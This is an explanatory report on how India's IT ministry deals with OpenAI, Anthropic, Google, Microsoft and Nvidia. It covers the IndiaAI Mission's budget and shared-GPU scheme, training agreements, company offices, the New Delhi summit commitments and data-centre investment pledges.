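# India's IT ministry and the big AI companies: access, offices and data-centre investment

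## What does India's IT ministry want for AI, and why does it need foreign companies?

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) handles computing, the internet and electronics manufacturing for India's central government. Since 2024 it has also run the country's main artificial intelligence (AI) programme. It wants India to have its own AI chips, models and applications, but the country relies on American companies for much of all three. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell models and computing services. The ministry's dealings with these five companies became frequent after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited New Delhi in February 2025.

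Ashwini Vaishnaw is the minister, and S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, is its senior civil servant. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, answers many of Parliament's questions about AI. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, works under MeitY, so the ministry also deals with AI models that are good at finding software weaknesses. MeitY leads on AI policy too, though it has moved slowly recently. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports the delay of a paper that Vaishnaw had promised in October would be ready within a month.

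MeitY does not control much of what foreign companies want from India. The finance ministry controls tax, including the largest concession on offer, a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from data centres in India. The states control land and much of the electricity supply, and they offer their own concessions on top of the federal tax break, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, handles meetings with other heads of government. MeitY also has to ask for its own funding, and in 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the ministry could not get the sums it needed into the budget, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives*.

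### The IndiaAI Mission

MeitY's main instrument is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. "Tech sovereignty" was among the reasons the government gave in PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The money covers five years and seven parts, which MeitY itemised for the upper house of Parliament in Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024):

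| Part | What it pays for | Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Shared GPUs | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian AI models | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships, teaching labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI tools for public problems | 689.05 |
| Datasets Platform | Non-personal data for developers | 199.55 |
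| Safe & Trusted AI | Safety tools and guidelines | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

Chips and models take 63 per cent between them. Safety gets 0.2 per cent, about $2.5 million over five years.

### How the shared-GPU scheme works

GPUs are the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The government does not own the ones it shares out. MeitY invites private cloud companies to bid, and the companies that pass buy the chips and keep them in their own data centres. The first round produced ten suppliers and 18,693 GPUs, and four more suppliers followed in the second, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Among them are Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services. (MeitY's own count in July 2026 was 15.)

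The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its price. Across the first three rounds, the lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 per GPU per hour, and around Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip. MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that bids in early 2025 averaged 42 per cent below market prices.

Start-ups, researchers, students, small businesses and government bodies can apply for subsidised GPU time. The applicant registers on a portal with a government digital identity, and an official checks the documents. The applicant then submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU hours, or about 26 days of use for eight GPUs. Larger requests go to a committee, which publishes its approvals once a month. A successful applicant has 30 days to start work and pays the supplier directly, minus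 the subsidy.

MeitY later told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that this subsidy covers up to 40 per cent of the cost. The full 40 per cent would reduce Rs 115 to Rs 69, close to the price the government now advertises. In March 2026 Prasada told Parliament that the scheme had 38,231 GPUs at around Rs 65 an hour, a figure reported in IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

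The March figure is safer than the higher counts in circulation. Vaishnaw announced in February 2026 that 20,000 more GPUs would arrive "in the coming weeks", according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*, and a trade-press item, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, put the total at 62,000. But Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, an undated notice on a MeitY website that the ministry last updated in October 2026, still gives "more than 38 thousand".

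The figure also counts chips on offer, whether or not they are in use. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. In response, MeitY is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government itself will buy five years of use and allocate it as applications arrive, which moves the risk of low demand from the supplier to the state.

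Two weeks later, the same newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that start-ups were waiting three to four months for GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, described the firm as "bottlenecked". Both accounts can be true, because several of the complaints are about taking delivery of hardware, whereas the official who spoke of a glut was talking about rented hours in a subsidised pool. The monthly committee and 30-day deadline may also suit university projects better than companies that need GPUs quickly, though nobody seems to have measured this. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government entities, the largest group, and 76 to start-ups and small firms.

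### The Indian models

More than 500 groups asked for help to build Indian models, and by February 2026 the mission had picked 12. The government's Press Information Bureau calls them all start-ups in *Democratising AI in India* (2026), but they include BharatGen, which the engineering institute IIT Bombay leads, and a laboratory of the large IT company Tech Mahindra. By July the ministry was counting proposals instead of groups, and it counted 20, with 12 for large models and eight for small ones.

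Some of the developers have released models. Sarvam AI, the best known, has released language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a product called Indus. Gnani.AI has a speech-to-speech model, BharatGen a set of multilingual models, and Avataar AI a video generator, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The developers keep the intellectual property, but the state may take a small share of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

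Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam received 4,096 Nvidia H100s from Yotta, with a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore towards a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore. Despite the headline, that is a 40 per cent subsidy. At Rs 140 an hour, the project cost would buy 17.6 million GPU hours, or about six months' use of those chips. Yet MeitY told Parliament in July 2026 that it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for all 237 approved projects together. The most likely explanation is that the parliamentary total leaves out the model builders, so it may be a poor guide to how busy the national pool is.

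### What the ministry says it wants

MeitY's broadest goal is what officials call the "full AI stack", meaning every layer an AI service depends on. The Press Information Bureau lists five layers: applications, models, compute, infrastructure and energy. Vaishnaw usually names only chips, models and applications. The ministry also consistently wants models that India can afford to build and run, and it pursues this mainly through the cheap GPU hours.

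Officials have given several reasons for wanting Indian models. In March 2025 Vaishnaw argued that models now free to use may not stay open, as TelecomTalk reported. The government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser warned in a white paper that relying only on foreign models could leave Indian languages and cultures poorly represented, and that any bias in those models would carry over into everything built on them.

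On 6 November 2026, Vaishnaw told reporters that the government was focused on making India "the application capital of the world". Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* led with the phrase. India could lead in applications while running all of them on foreign models. This raises the question of whether the ministry had quietly scaled back its ambitions.

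The evidence points only to a change of emphasis. Vaishnaw was answering a question about a fall in AI shares, and the news agency PTI wrote that India "remains" focused on the goal, in a report Rediff published as *India's AI Ambition* (2026). He was speaking at the opening of a portal for semiconductor subsidies, where he also said that the plan for an Indian GPU was nearly settled. In July he had promised the industry more computing power. The stress on applications was not new either, since the February backgrounder had already put wide everyday use at the centre of India's approach. A change of aim would show up in the budget. Applications have about a third as much money as models there, and there is no sign of money moving between the two.

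If Indian companies succeed with applications before Indian models are good enough to run them, India will need foreign models more than it does now.

### Where India depends on others

Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (June 2026) named foreign computing power, software frameworks and AI platforms as the weak points. The official record supports most of this, and India depends most on foreign companies at the bottom of the stack.

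**Chips.** At least 14,376 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, or 77 per cent, were Nvidia's H100 and H200. AMD, another American company, supplied some of the rest, and the scheme also has 1,050 of Google's TPUs. MeitY concedes on its Digital India site that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", which it does not name. Taiwan fits best, because American firms lead in design while Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung do most of the manufacturing, according to ThePrint. Assembling servers in India does little to reduce this dependence. A MeitY joint secretary said that the GPU makes up almost 90 per cent of a server's cost and that India does not make high-performance ones, according to *Centre to revise PLI 2.0 incentives in view of high GPU prices*. In March 2025 the ministry hoped for an Indian GPU within three to five years, but twenty months later it was still finalising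 the plan.

Developers mostly program Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so they would have to rewrite and retest their code to switch to an Indian GPU or any other maker's chip.

**Models.** India, unlike most countries, has working models of its own, but the most capable ones come from abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic charge Indian firms by the token, a small unit of text, so the bill grows with use. Firms can instead run a freely available model on GPUs they control. Many of the best free models are Chinese. Rhodium Group considers these attractive for India's own model programme, which it says has struggled to build frontier models (among the most capable in existence) from scratch.

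**Data centres and energy.** India is stronger here. The suppliers in the GPU scheme are largely Indian, and more than half of the country's generating capacity is now non-fossil. But in early 2026 India had only 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, compared with nearly 20 per cent of the world's data, and foreign companies are paying for much of the expansion. Google's planned $15 billion centre in Visakhapatnam will cost about twelve times as much as the whole IndiaAI Mission.

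India needs the least help with the **applications** layer. Its IT industry earns about $300 billion a year and employs six million people, which partly explains why the minister talks about applications so much.

In August 2026 the government told Parliament that its AI and chip programmes were meant to reduce dependence on overseas technology.

### Buying access or building at home

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, has long argued that India should aim to be the world's "use-case capital", letting others spend billions on models and putting the results to work. Vivek Raghavan, who has a commercial interest in the question as a co-founder of Sarvam, warns that this approach leads to "technological colonisation". Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) found that his warning gained weight that June, when Washington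 restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models. The next month, Konark Bhandari of the think tank Carnegie India made a similar argument in *Build, Not Buy* (2026), saying that India should stop asking what it can build on other people's infrastructure and start asking what the world needs.

Indian developers still need foreign chips even when they build their own models. Sarvam trained on American chips. An eight-exaflop supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2026 to fund in India will also use American chips, from Cerebras, though Indian rules will govern the data. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) treats that deal as a model of "managed interdependence" and considers full independence unrealistic for most countries.

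That seems right for chips, but losing access to foreign models can do harm sooner. A GPU already in Mumbai keeps working if Washington stops the next shipment, while access to a model on a company's servers in America can end within hours. This is the best argument for publicly funding Indian models, even if they never catch up with the leaders, provided they are good enough for work that cannot be interrupted.

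By July 2026, MeitY was both testing critical software with other companies' frontier models and speeding up work on Indian ones, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026).

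## What has the ministry agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic?

MeitY and OpenAI have signed one publicly known agreement, a June 2025 memorandum of understanding on AI skills training. The ministry had no known agreement with Anthropic when the two began talks in 2026 about Mythos, the company's restricted line of models. Both companies joined voluntary commitments that Vaishnaw announced at a summit in February 2026. Their bigger deals in India, including OpenAI's data-centre plan, are with Indian companies.

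### Altman's visit

Vaishnaw met Altman in New Delhi on 5 February 2025. About two weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best and, by DeepSeek's account, had cost far less to train. Altman was touring Asia seeking new alliances, according to an AFP report in Mathrubhumi (2025), and had signed a deal with the South Korean technology company Kakao on 4 February.

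DeepSeek's success helped IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's case for cheap Indian models. India landed an unmanned craft on the Moon in 2023 for much less than other countries had spent, and Vaishnaw, speaking alongside Altman, asked why it could not do the same with an AI model. He promised the audience, many of them from start-ups, an "open competition" for AI projects, according to ThePrint's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw meets OpenAI’s Sam Altman, discuss collaboration* (2025). He had recently said that India would have its first foundation model, a large general-purpose model, within ten months. While the ministry was seeking to work with OpenAI, the government was also planning to host an open model like that of OpenAI's new rival, DeepSeek, on Indian servers.

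Altman had good commercial reasons to be agreeable. He said that India was OpenAI's second-largest market and that the number of users there had tripled in a year. He told a closed meeting of developers that India "should be one of the leaders of the AI revolution".

On his 2025 visit, Altman also explained an old remark. At an event in Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan had asked him whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build something substantial in foundation models. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training them, but that people should try anyway. He soon complained that the quotation had been taken out of context, since the question was about a budget of $10 million. In 2025 he instead said that he had been talking about a particular moment in the growth of ever-larger models, and that developers had since learned to make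 small models much better. One method is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. He thought building such models was still not cheap, but that India could do it.

After the meeting, Vaishnaw wrote on X that he and Altman had discussed India's plan for "the entire AI stack" and that Altman was "willing to collaborate with India on all three" layers (GPUs, models and apps). He gave no details, and his account is the main evidence of the offer. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI keen to collaborate with India on AI* quotes Altman more fully, but he only praises what India has done at every layer and promises nothing specific.

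The finance ministry was more wary. On 29 January 2025 it had told its staff not to use ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar tools on office computers and devices, because they put confidential government documents at risk. The notice became public just before Altman arrived.

ANI, the news agency that wrote the report ThePrint carried, had sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training on its articles without permission. OpenAI replied that Indian courts had no jurisdiction, partly because it had no office in the country and kept its training data elsewhere. MeitY does not lead on copyright, so a committee under the commerce ministry took up the question. In December 2025 the committee proposed giving AI companies an automatic right to train on Indian works to which they have lawful access, in return for royalties.

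### Computing: a lease with Tata

OpenAI made its first announcement on computing a year later. On 18 February 2026, during the AI summit in Delhi, OpenAI (2026) said it would become the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Tata group's IT company. The arrangement is part of Stargate, OpenAI's worldwide data-centre programme. It starts at 100 megawatts of capacity and could grow to one gigawatt "over time".

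Even the first stage, at 100 megawatts, would be large by Indian standards. If each H100 GPU needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that stage could run more than 60,000 of them. This is over one and a half times the number of GPUs in the government's shared pool. The announcement gave no price or opening date.

In September 2026 HyperVault said it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to one gigawatt. It and its partners expect to invest up to Rs 70,000 crore, which *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (Stan, 2026) gives as $7.4 billion. A gigawatt of AI computing usually costs tens of billions of dollars including chips, so this sum probably covers the site, buildings, power and cooling, with customers buying most of the chips.

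The company's filing, as described in The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026), mentions "frontier AI companies" as customers but does not name OpenAI. HyperVault will build in phases as demand appears, so it is too early to treat the gigawatt as OpenAI's or assume OpenAI's first 100 megawatts will be in Hyderabad. TCS also has other partners, including AMD, with which it plans to deploy up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity.

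MeitY is not a party to any of this. A. Revanth Reddy, chief minister of the state of Telangana, called the Hyderabad campus "historic". OpenAI has not offered anything towards an Indian GPU or the shared pool. It is a large new customer for computing in India, which may help to get data centres built, but it will use the capacity itself.

OpenAI describes the Tata project as "sovereign AI infrastructure". The company's most advanced models would run in India, data would stay in the country, and the system would meet the security rules for government work. This is a form of sovereign hosting, in which a foreign company's model runs on computers in India under Indian law. It could address the finance ministry's worry about confidential documents.

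A lease with OpenAI would be less useful to a government worried about losing access, because OpenAI would still own the models and decide which versions to offer. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every organisation relying on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch has an interest in saying so because he sells an alternative to American models, but his argument applies here. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser who wanted countries to build on American systems, told the same summit that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology". Under a lease, India would use the technology without owning it.

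It is hard to establish how much Indian ministries use these companies' products. In July 2026 a media report claimed that MeitY had directed ministries not to deploy OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models. The government's fact-checkers called the report fake, according to Webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). Their denial means that there was no ban, but it doesn't show that ministries had adopted the models.

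### Models: credits for start-ups

OpenAI and MeitY have announced no joint model, and OpenAI is not among the groups that the IndiaAI Mission pays to build one. The closest commitment is OpenAI's promise, in the June 2025 agreement, to give 50 mission-approved fellows or start-ups credits for using its models over the internet. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI and IndiaAI Launch OpenAI Academy in India* values the credits at "up to USD 100,000" without making clear whether each recipient gets that much. The offer is worth up to $5 million in total if each does, or up to $2,000 per recipient if all 50 share the sum equally.

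Under either reading, the credits help people build applications on OpenAI's models. A start-up that uses the credits well becomes a paying customer when they run out. That may be a fair exchange for a small company that can't afford to train a model, but it doesn't help develop the Indian models Vaishnaw was asking about in February 2025.

### Applications and skills: the training agreement

OpenAI and the IndiaAI Mission signed their memorandum on 5 June 2025 and launched the OpenAI Academy, a free training programme, in India the same day. This was the Academy's first expansion outside the United States. A photograph in *OpenAI Academy launched in India in partnership with IndiaAI Mission* (Kumar, 2025) shows Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, with the signed document. Vaishnaw, who was listed as a speaker at the launch, described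 the agreement as a step towards "democratising access to knowledge and technology".

OpenAI and the IndiaAI Mission agreed to publish OpenAI's courses on the OpenAI Academy site and the mission's FutureSkills portal. They also planned training for public servants in English, Hindi and four regional languages, according to *IndiaAI Mission signs MoU for OpenAI Academy in India* (Sadashiv, 2025). OpenAI promised to help train one million educators in generative AI, but neither side appears to have published how many have taken part.

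MeitY gets course material that it would otherwise have to produce itself for a portal, and OpenAI gets an official route to teachers and civil servants who may then prefer its products. Kwon was open about the commercial interest. In an interview on launch day, he called India one of OpenAI's most important countries and said the company was looking for infrastructure partners there, according to The Week's *OpenAI bets big on India* (2025).

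OpenAI's later education work has mostly not involved the ministry. In August 2025 it started a Learning Accelerator with partners including the engineering institute IIT Madras (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator, India-First Initiative; Partners with IIT Madras, Others*). In February 2026 it announced more than 100,000 licences for the education version of ChatGPT, for institutions including the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. These two institutes are public bodies, but they come under the education and health ministries. TCS became the first organisation outside the United States to take part in OpenAI's professional certificates, and the Tata group plans to give ChatGPT to its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS.

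Of the three layers that Vaishnaw named, then, only applications and skills produced an agreement with his own ministry.

### The offices

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it would open an office in Delhi later that year. Vaishnaw welcomed the decision and linked it to the IndiaAI Mission. The company already had a public policy lead for India, Pragya Misra, and its new hires were in education and marketing, according to Inc42's *PM Modi Meets Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. These roles suggest that the office was more for sales and government relations than for research. The office also made it harder for OpenAI to repeat, in any later lawsuit, its argument from the ANI case that it had no office in India.

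By February 2026 OpenAI had what it called an "existing presence" in New Delhi and planned to open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru by the end of the year. It claimed more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India, about 7 per cent of the population. It did not disclose its Indian revenue, which may be small for that many users. In August 2025 it had introduced ChatGPT Go, its cheapest subscription anywhere, at Rs 399 (less than $5) a month.

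Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry, in February 2026. It is the company's second office in Asia, after Tokyo. Anthropic announced it in October 2025, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was visiting India. Irina Ghose, the managing director for India, leads the office. Her team helps businesses and start-ups design and build products on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and is hiring locally.

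The location suits Anthropic's customers in India, where the company reported that nearly half of Claude's use was for computing and mathematical tasks and another 12 per cent for education. India was the second-largest market for its Claude.ai service. Its annualised revenue there had doubled in the roughly four months since October, but without a starting figure the size of the business is unclear. Customers include Air India and the payments company Razorpay. Cognizant, an American IT company with a large Indian workforce, is giving Claude to 350,000 employees worldwide. Anthropic also announced a partnership with Infosys during the summit, according to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*.

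Some of the office's work is with non-profits. Pratham, a large education charity, was testing a Claude-based exam-practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools and wanted to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026. India has 50 million pending court cases, and Adalat AI launched a WhatsApp helpline that gives litigants updates on theirs.

Anthropic's Amodei may have met someone from MeitY when he visited India in October 2025, but no public account seems to confirm it. He met Modi, who publicly welcomed the company. The official account of that meeting from PMIndia (2025) covers Anthropic's expansion and the fivefold growth since June in the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, but does not mention Vaishnaw or the ministry. *Anthropic to Enter India with Bengaluru Office in the Coming Months*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says Amodei was also seeing "government officials"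 on the trip but does not name them.

Anthropic's Bengaluru announcement describes one government project, but it belongs to the statistics ministry. With help from a non-profit, that ministry built a server that lets AI systems look up official figures. The server uses a standard that Anthropic created and gave to the Linux Foundation, so other companies' models can use the server too. Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's government when it opened an office there, but it announced nothing similar in Bengaluru.

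### What the companies signed at the summit

On 19 February 2026, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. He called the company leaders to the stage, where Modi joined them.

There are two commitments. The first is to study how people use AI and publish the results as anonymous totals, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and skills. The second is to test AI systems more thoroughly in different languages and cultures, especially in developing countries. Some summaries count four, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that Vaishnaw announced two and then read out the language pledge in three slightly different versions.

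Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, count thirteen signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI pact, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also names Google, Microsoft and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Nvidia is not among the ten signatories named here.

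The commitments are not binding, and MeitY has no inspection or enforcement role. The companies are to publish their usage findings by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire for AI developers that grew out of a G7 agreement.

Fortune's report called these "safety commitments", which is generous because the New Delhi text contains nothing like the promise sixteen companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to set out how they would handle severe risks from their models. The language pledge has some safety value, because a model's safeguards can work less well outside English, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety tests to more languages. The governments' own declaration did not contain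 the word "safety", which appeared 15 times in Bletchley's.

Reactions differed on how much this mattered. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, told Fortune that having any commitments was "a good sign" and hoped binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome. He was only partly right about child safety, since IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* includes a separate document on it.

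The commitments also covered work that some companies were already doing. In July, Anthropic (2026) published an account of how it meets its voluntary promises. Under the New Delhi heading, it listed its Economic Index, a series of studies it had started a year before the summit, based on millions of anonymised conversations with Claude. It also listed the multilingual test results it publishes with new models.

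Anthropic's newer work in India may matter more to the ministry. The company had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages when the Bengaluru office opened. It then began working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well AI handles Indian tasks in fields such as farming and law. Anthropic plans to publish the tests, which would let MeitY and Indian developers use them on any model, including Sarvam's.

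## What have Google, Microsoft and Nvidia promised India, and on what terms?

Google has pledged about $15 billion to India for 2026 to 2030, mainly for a group of data centres on the east coast. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for 2026 to 2029. Nvidia, by contrast, mostly sells chips to the Indian companies that build data centres. The pledges are the companies' own spending plans, which they can slow down or change. India's main concessions in return come from the finance ministry and the states. The IT ministry (MeitY) has welcomed the money and asked for extras, with mixed results.

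### Google's data centres in Visakhapatnam

In July 2025 two state government sources told Reuters that Google would spend $6 billion on a one-gigawatt data centre and its power supply in Visakhapatnam, a port in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The $6 billion included $2 billion for renewable energy, according to Deccan Herald's *Google to invest $6 billion in data centre in Andhra Pradesh*.

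On 14 October 2025 Google announced a plan that cost two and a half times as much. Google does not seem to have explained the increase, but the October plan includes a landing point for undersea cables, new transmission lines and energy storage, and the earlier figure may also have left out the computing equipment. Google made a case to Americans too. Google Cloud's *Google Announces First AI Hub in India* (2025) cited a study the company had commissioned, which estimated that the project would add at least $15 billion to American GDP over the same five years.

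Two Indian partners, AdaniConneX (a data-centre joint venture of the Adani group) and Nxtra (which belongs to the telecoms company Airtel), lead the construction of the buildings and connecting infrastructure. Google runs its AI services there. Vaishnaw and the state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, attended the ground-breaking on 28 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub* (2026).

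The plan has three campuses. Google does not disclose the capacity of individual sites, but *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, from the opposition campaign Stop Dirty Data Centers, lists 1 GW at Tarluvada, 1 GW at Rambilli and 512 MW at Adavivaram. The total of about 2.5 GW is well above the "gigawatt-scale" in Google's statements, so the campaign may be counting the capacity the sites could eventually hold.

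By August 2026, builders had stripped a hillside above the site to red earth and cut it into terraces, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). The first phase should open in 2028. Naidu has promised to open it on 15 August, India's Independence Day, according to Aruna's *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (2026).

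### What Vaishnaw asked Google for

Vaishnaw used the October 2025 launch to ask Google for chips, training and cables.

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wanted Google to offer its TPUs through the IndiaAI Mission's shared pool, where they would "compete with Nvidia's GPUs". Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian confirmed that a significant portion of the new computing capacity would join the pool, according to APAC Media's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Welcomes Google’s $15 Billion AI Hub in Andhra* (2025). That commitment would be the most valuable thing MeitY obtained from Google, but the evidence is weak. Google's own announcement does not mention it, and Construction World's *Google to Invest USD 15 Billion in AI Hub at Visakhapatnam* reports only the request. The TPUs already in the pool came from two Indian companies, Sify and Ishan Infotech, according to telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs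 to IndiaAI GPU cluster*.

Vaishnaw asked for IT professionals to be retrained at a "very, very major, rapid scale". Google agreed to provide training, but the programmes it announced for Visakhapatnam are much smaller and mostly serve other groups. One will train more than 1,000 local workers for jobs such as construction, welding and running facilities, and another will teach cloud computing and generative AI to more than 1,200 students and educators. Google Cloud also hosts the government's online training platform for civil servants, which supports over 20 million people, though this involves hosting courses rather than teaching them.

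Vaishnaw also asked Google for a cable from Visakhapatnam to Sittwe in Myanmar, which India could extend overland to its poorly connected north-eastern states (also reported in News On AIR's *Google’s Gigawatt-Scale AI Hub in Andhra Pradesh to Advance India AI Mission*, 2025). He proposed turning the Andaman and Nicobar Islands into a hub for international internet traffic as well, because Singapore was "all choked". Google's new routes instead run to Singapore, South Africa and Australia, according to Quigley's *Announcing America-India Connect and new investments to advance global AI access* (2026). Google has neither adopted nor publicly refused Vaishnaw's two ideas.

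Vaishnaw said in May 2026 that Google was exploring manufacturing servers and drones in India, according to The Tribune's *Ashwini Vaishnaw says Google exploring investments in AI infrastructure*. He gave no investment figure.

### Microsoft's $17.5 billion

Microsoft first pledged $3 billion in January 2025, to be spent over two years on data centres and training. It pledged $17.5 billion on 9 December 2025, after its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Modi. DW's *India* (2025) describes the second pledge as the company's largest investment in Asia. Microsoft says this money is in addition to the $3 billion, which it expected to finish spending by the end of 2026.

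The larger pledge covers cloud and AI infrastructure, training and "ongoing operations". Microsoft counts its workforce of more than 22,000 people in India as part of these operations, so some of the money will presumably pay salaries it would have paid anyway. The announcement gives no breakdown. Microsoft's main building project is a new group of data centres in Hyderabad, which it planned to open in mid-2026. It will also expand three existing groups.

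Microsoft also introduced two cloud services for customers who want more local control. Its Sovereign Public Cloud runs in Microsoft's Indian data centres, with added controls to help customers follow their own rules. Its Sovereign Private Cloud runs in a data centre belonging to the customer or a partner, and can work without a connection to Microsoft. The private cloud would be more useful to a ministry worried about losing access. The ministry could use it to run an Indian model, or any other model it was free to copy, without a live link to an American company, though it would still depend on Microsoft for software updates.

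The government project in the announcement belongs to the labour ministry. Microsoft is adding AI to e-Shram, which connects informal workers to welfare schemes, and to the National Career Service, a jobs platform. The new features include job matching, automated résumés and access in several languages. Microsoft says they will benefit more than 310 million workers. The features use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, so OpenAI's technology has reached a large Indian public service through Microsoft and the labour ministry. Vaishnaw contributed only a statement welcoming the investment.

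Microsoft also doubled its training target to 20 million people by 2030. It had trained 5.6 million since January 2025 and linked the programmes to jobs or business opportunities for 125,000 of them, about 2 per cent.

### Nvidia and the Indian GPU

Nvidia can profit from India's data centres without owning any. Projects at the conglomerate Reliance, the engineering company Larsen & Toubro, Yotta and Sarvam rely on its chips, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026). Yotta alone plans a cluster of 20,736 chips, more than half the number in the government's shared pool. Ruchica S reports in *Nvidia After Jensen Huang. Are India's AI Chip Deals on Track?* that Yotta's project had already been delayed by November 2026.

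MeitY has no publicly known agreement with Nvidia. Indian cloud companies buy the chips for the shared pool, so the ministry has little bargaining power over price or delivery. This helps explain why Vaishnaw was so keen on Google's TPUs.

American export rules could also limit the supply. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. India fell into the middle group, and the rule would have limited each country in it to importing roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through the end of 2027, unless buyers obtained special status from Washington. A project the size of Yotta's would have used at least two-fifths of that allowance. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

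Washington's concern about China may still affect Indian buyers. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came under scrutiny over a suspected Chinese intelligence operative, and he resigned on 12 November. Business Today's *India's AI infrastructure bet* (2026) asked how exposed this left Indian cloud providers. A new chief executive has every reason to keep selling to them, so tighter checks on customers are a more practical worry. By 1 December Nvidia was creating senior security and compliance posts and planning further reviews of overseas cloud providers that use its chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* (2026). These reviews could slow deliveries even to Indian companies that have done nothing wrong.

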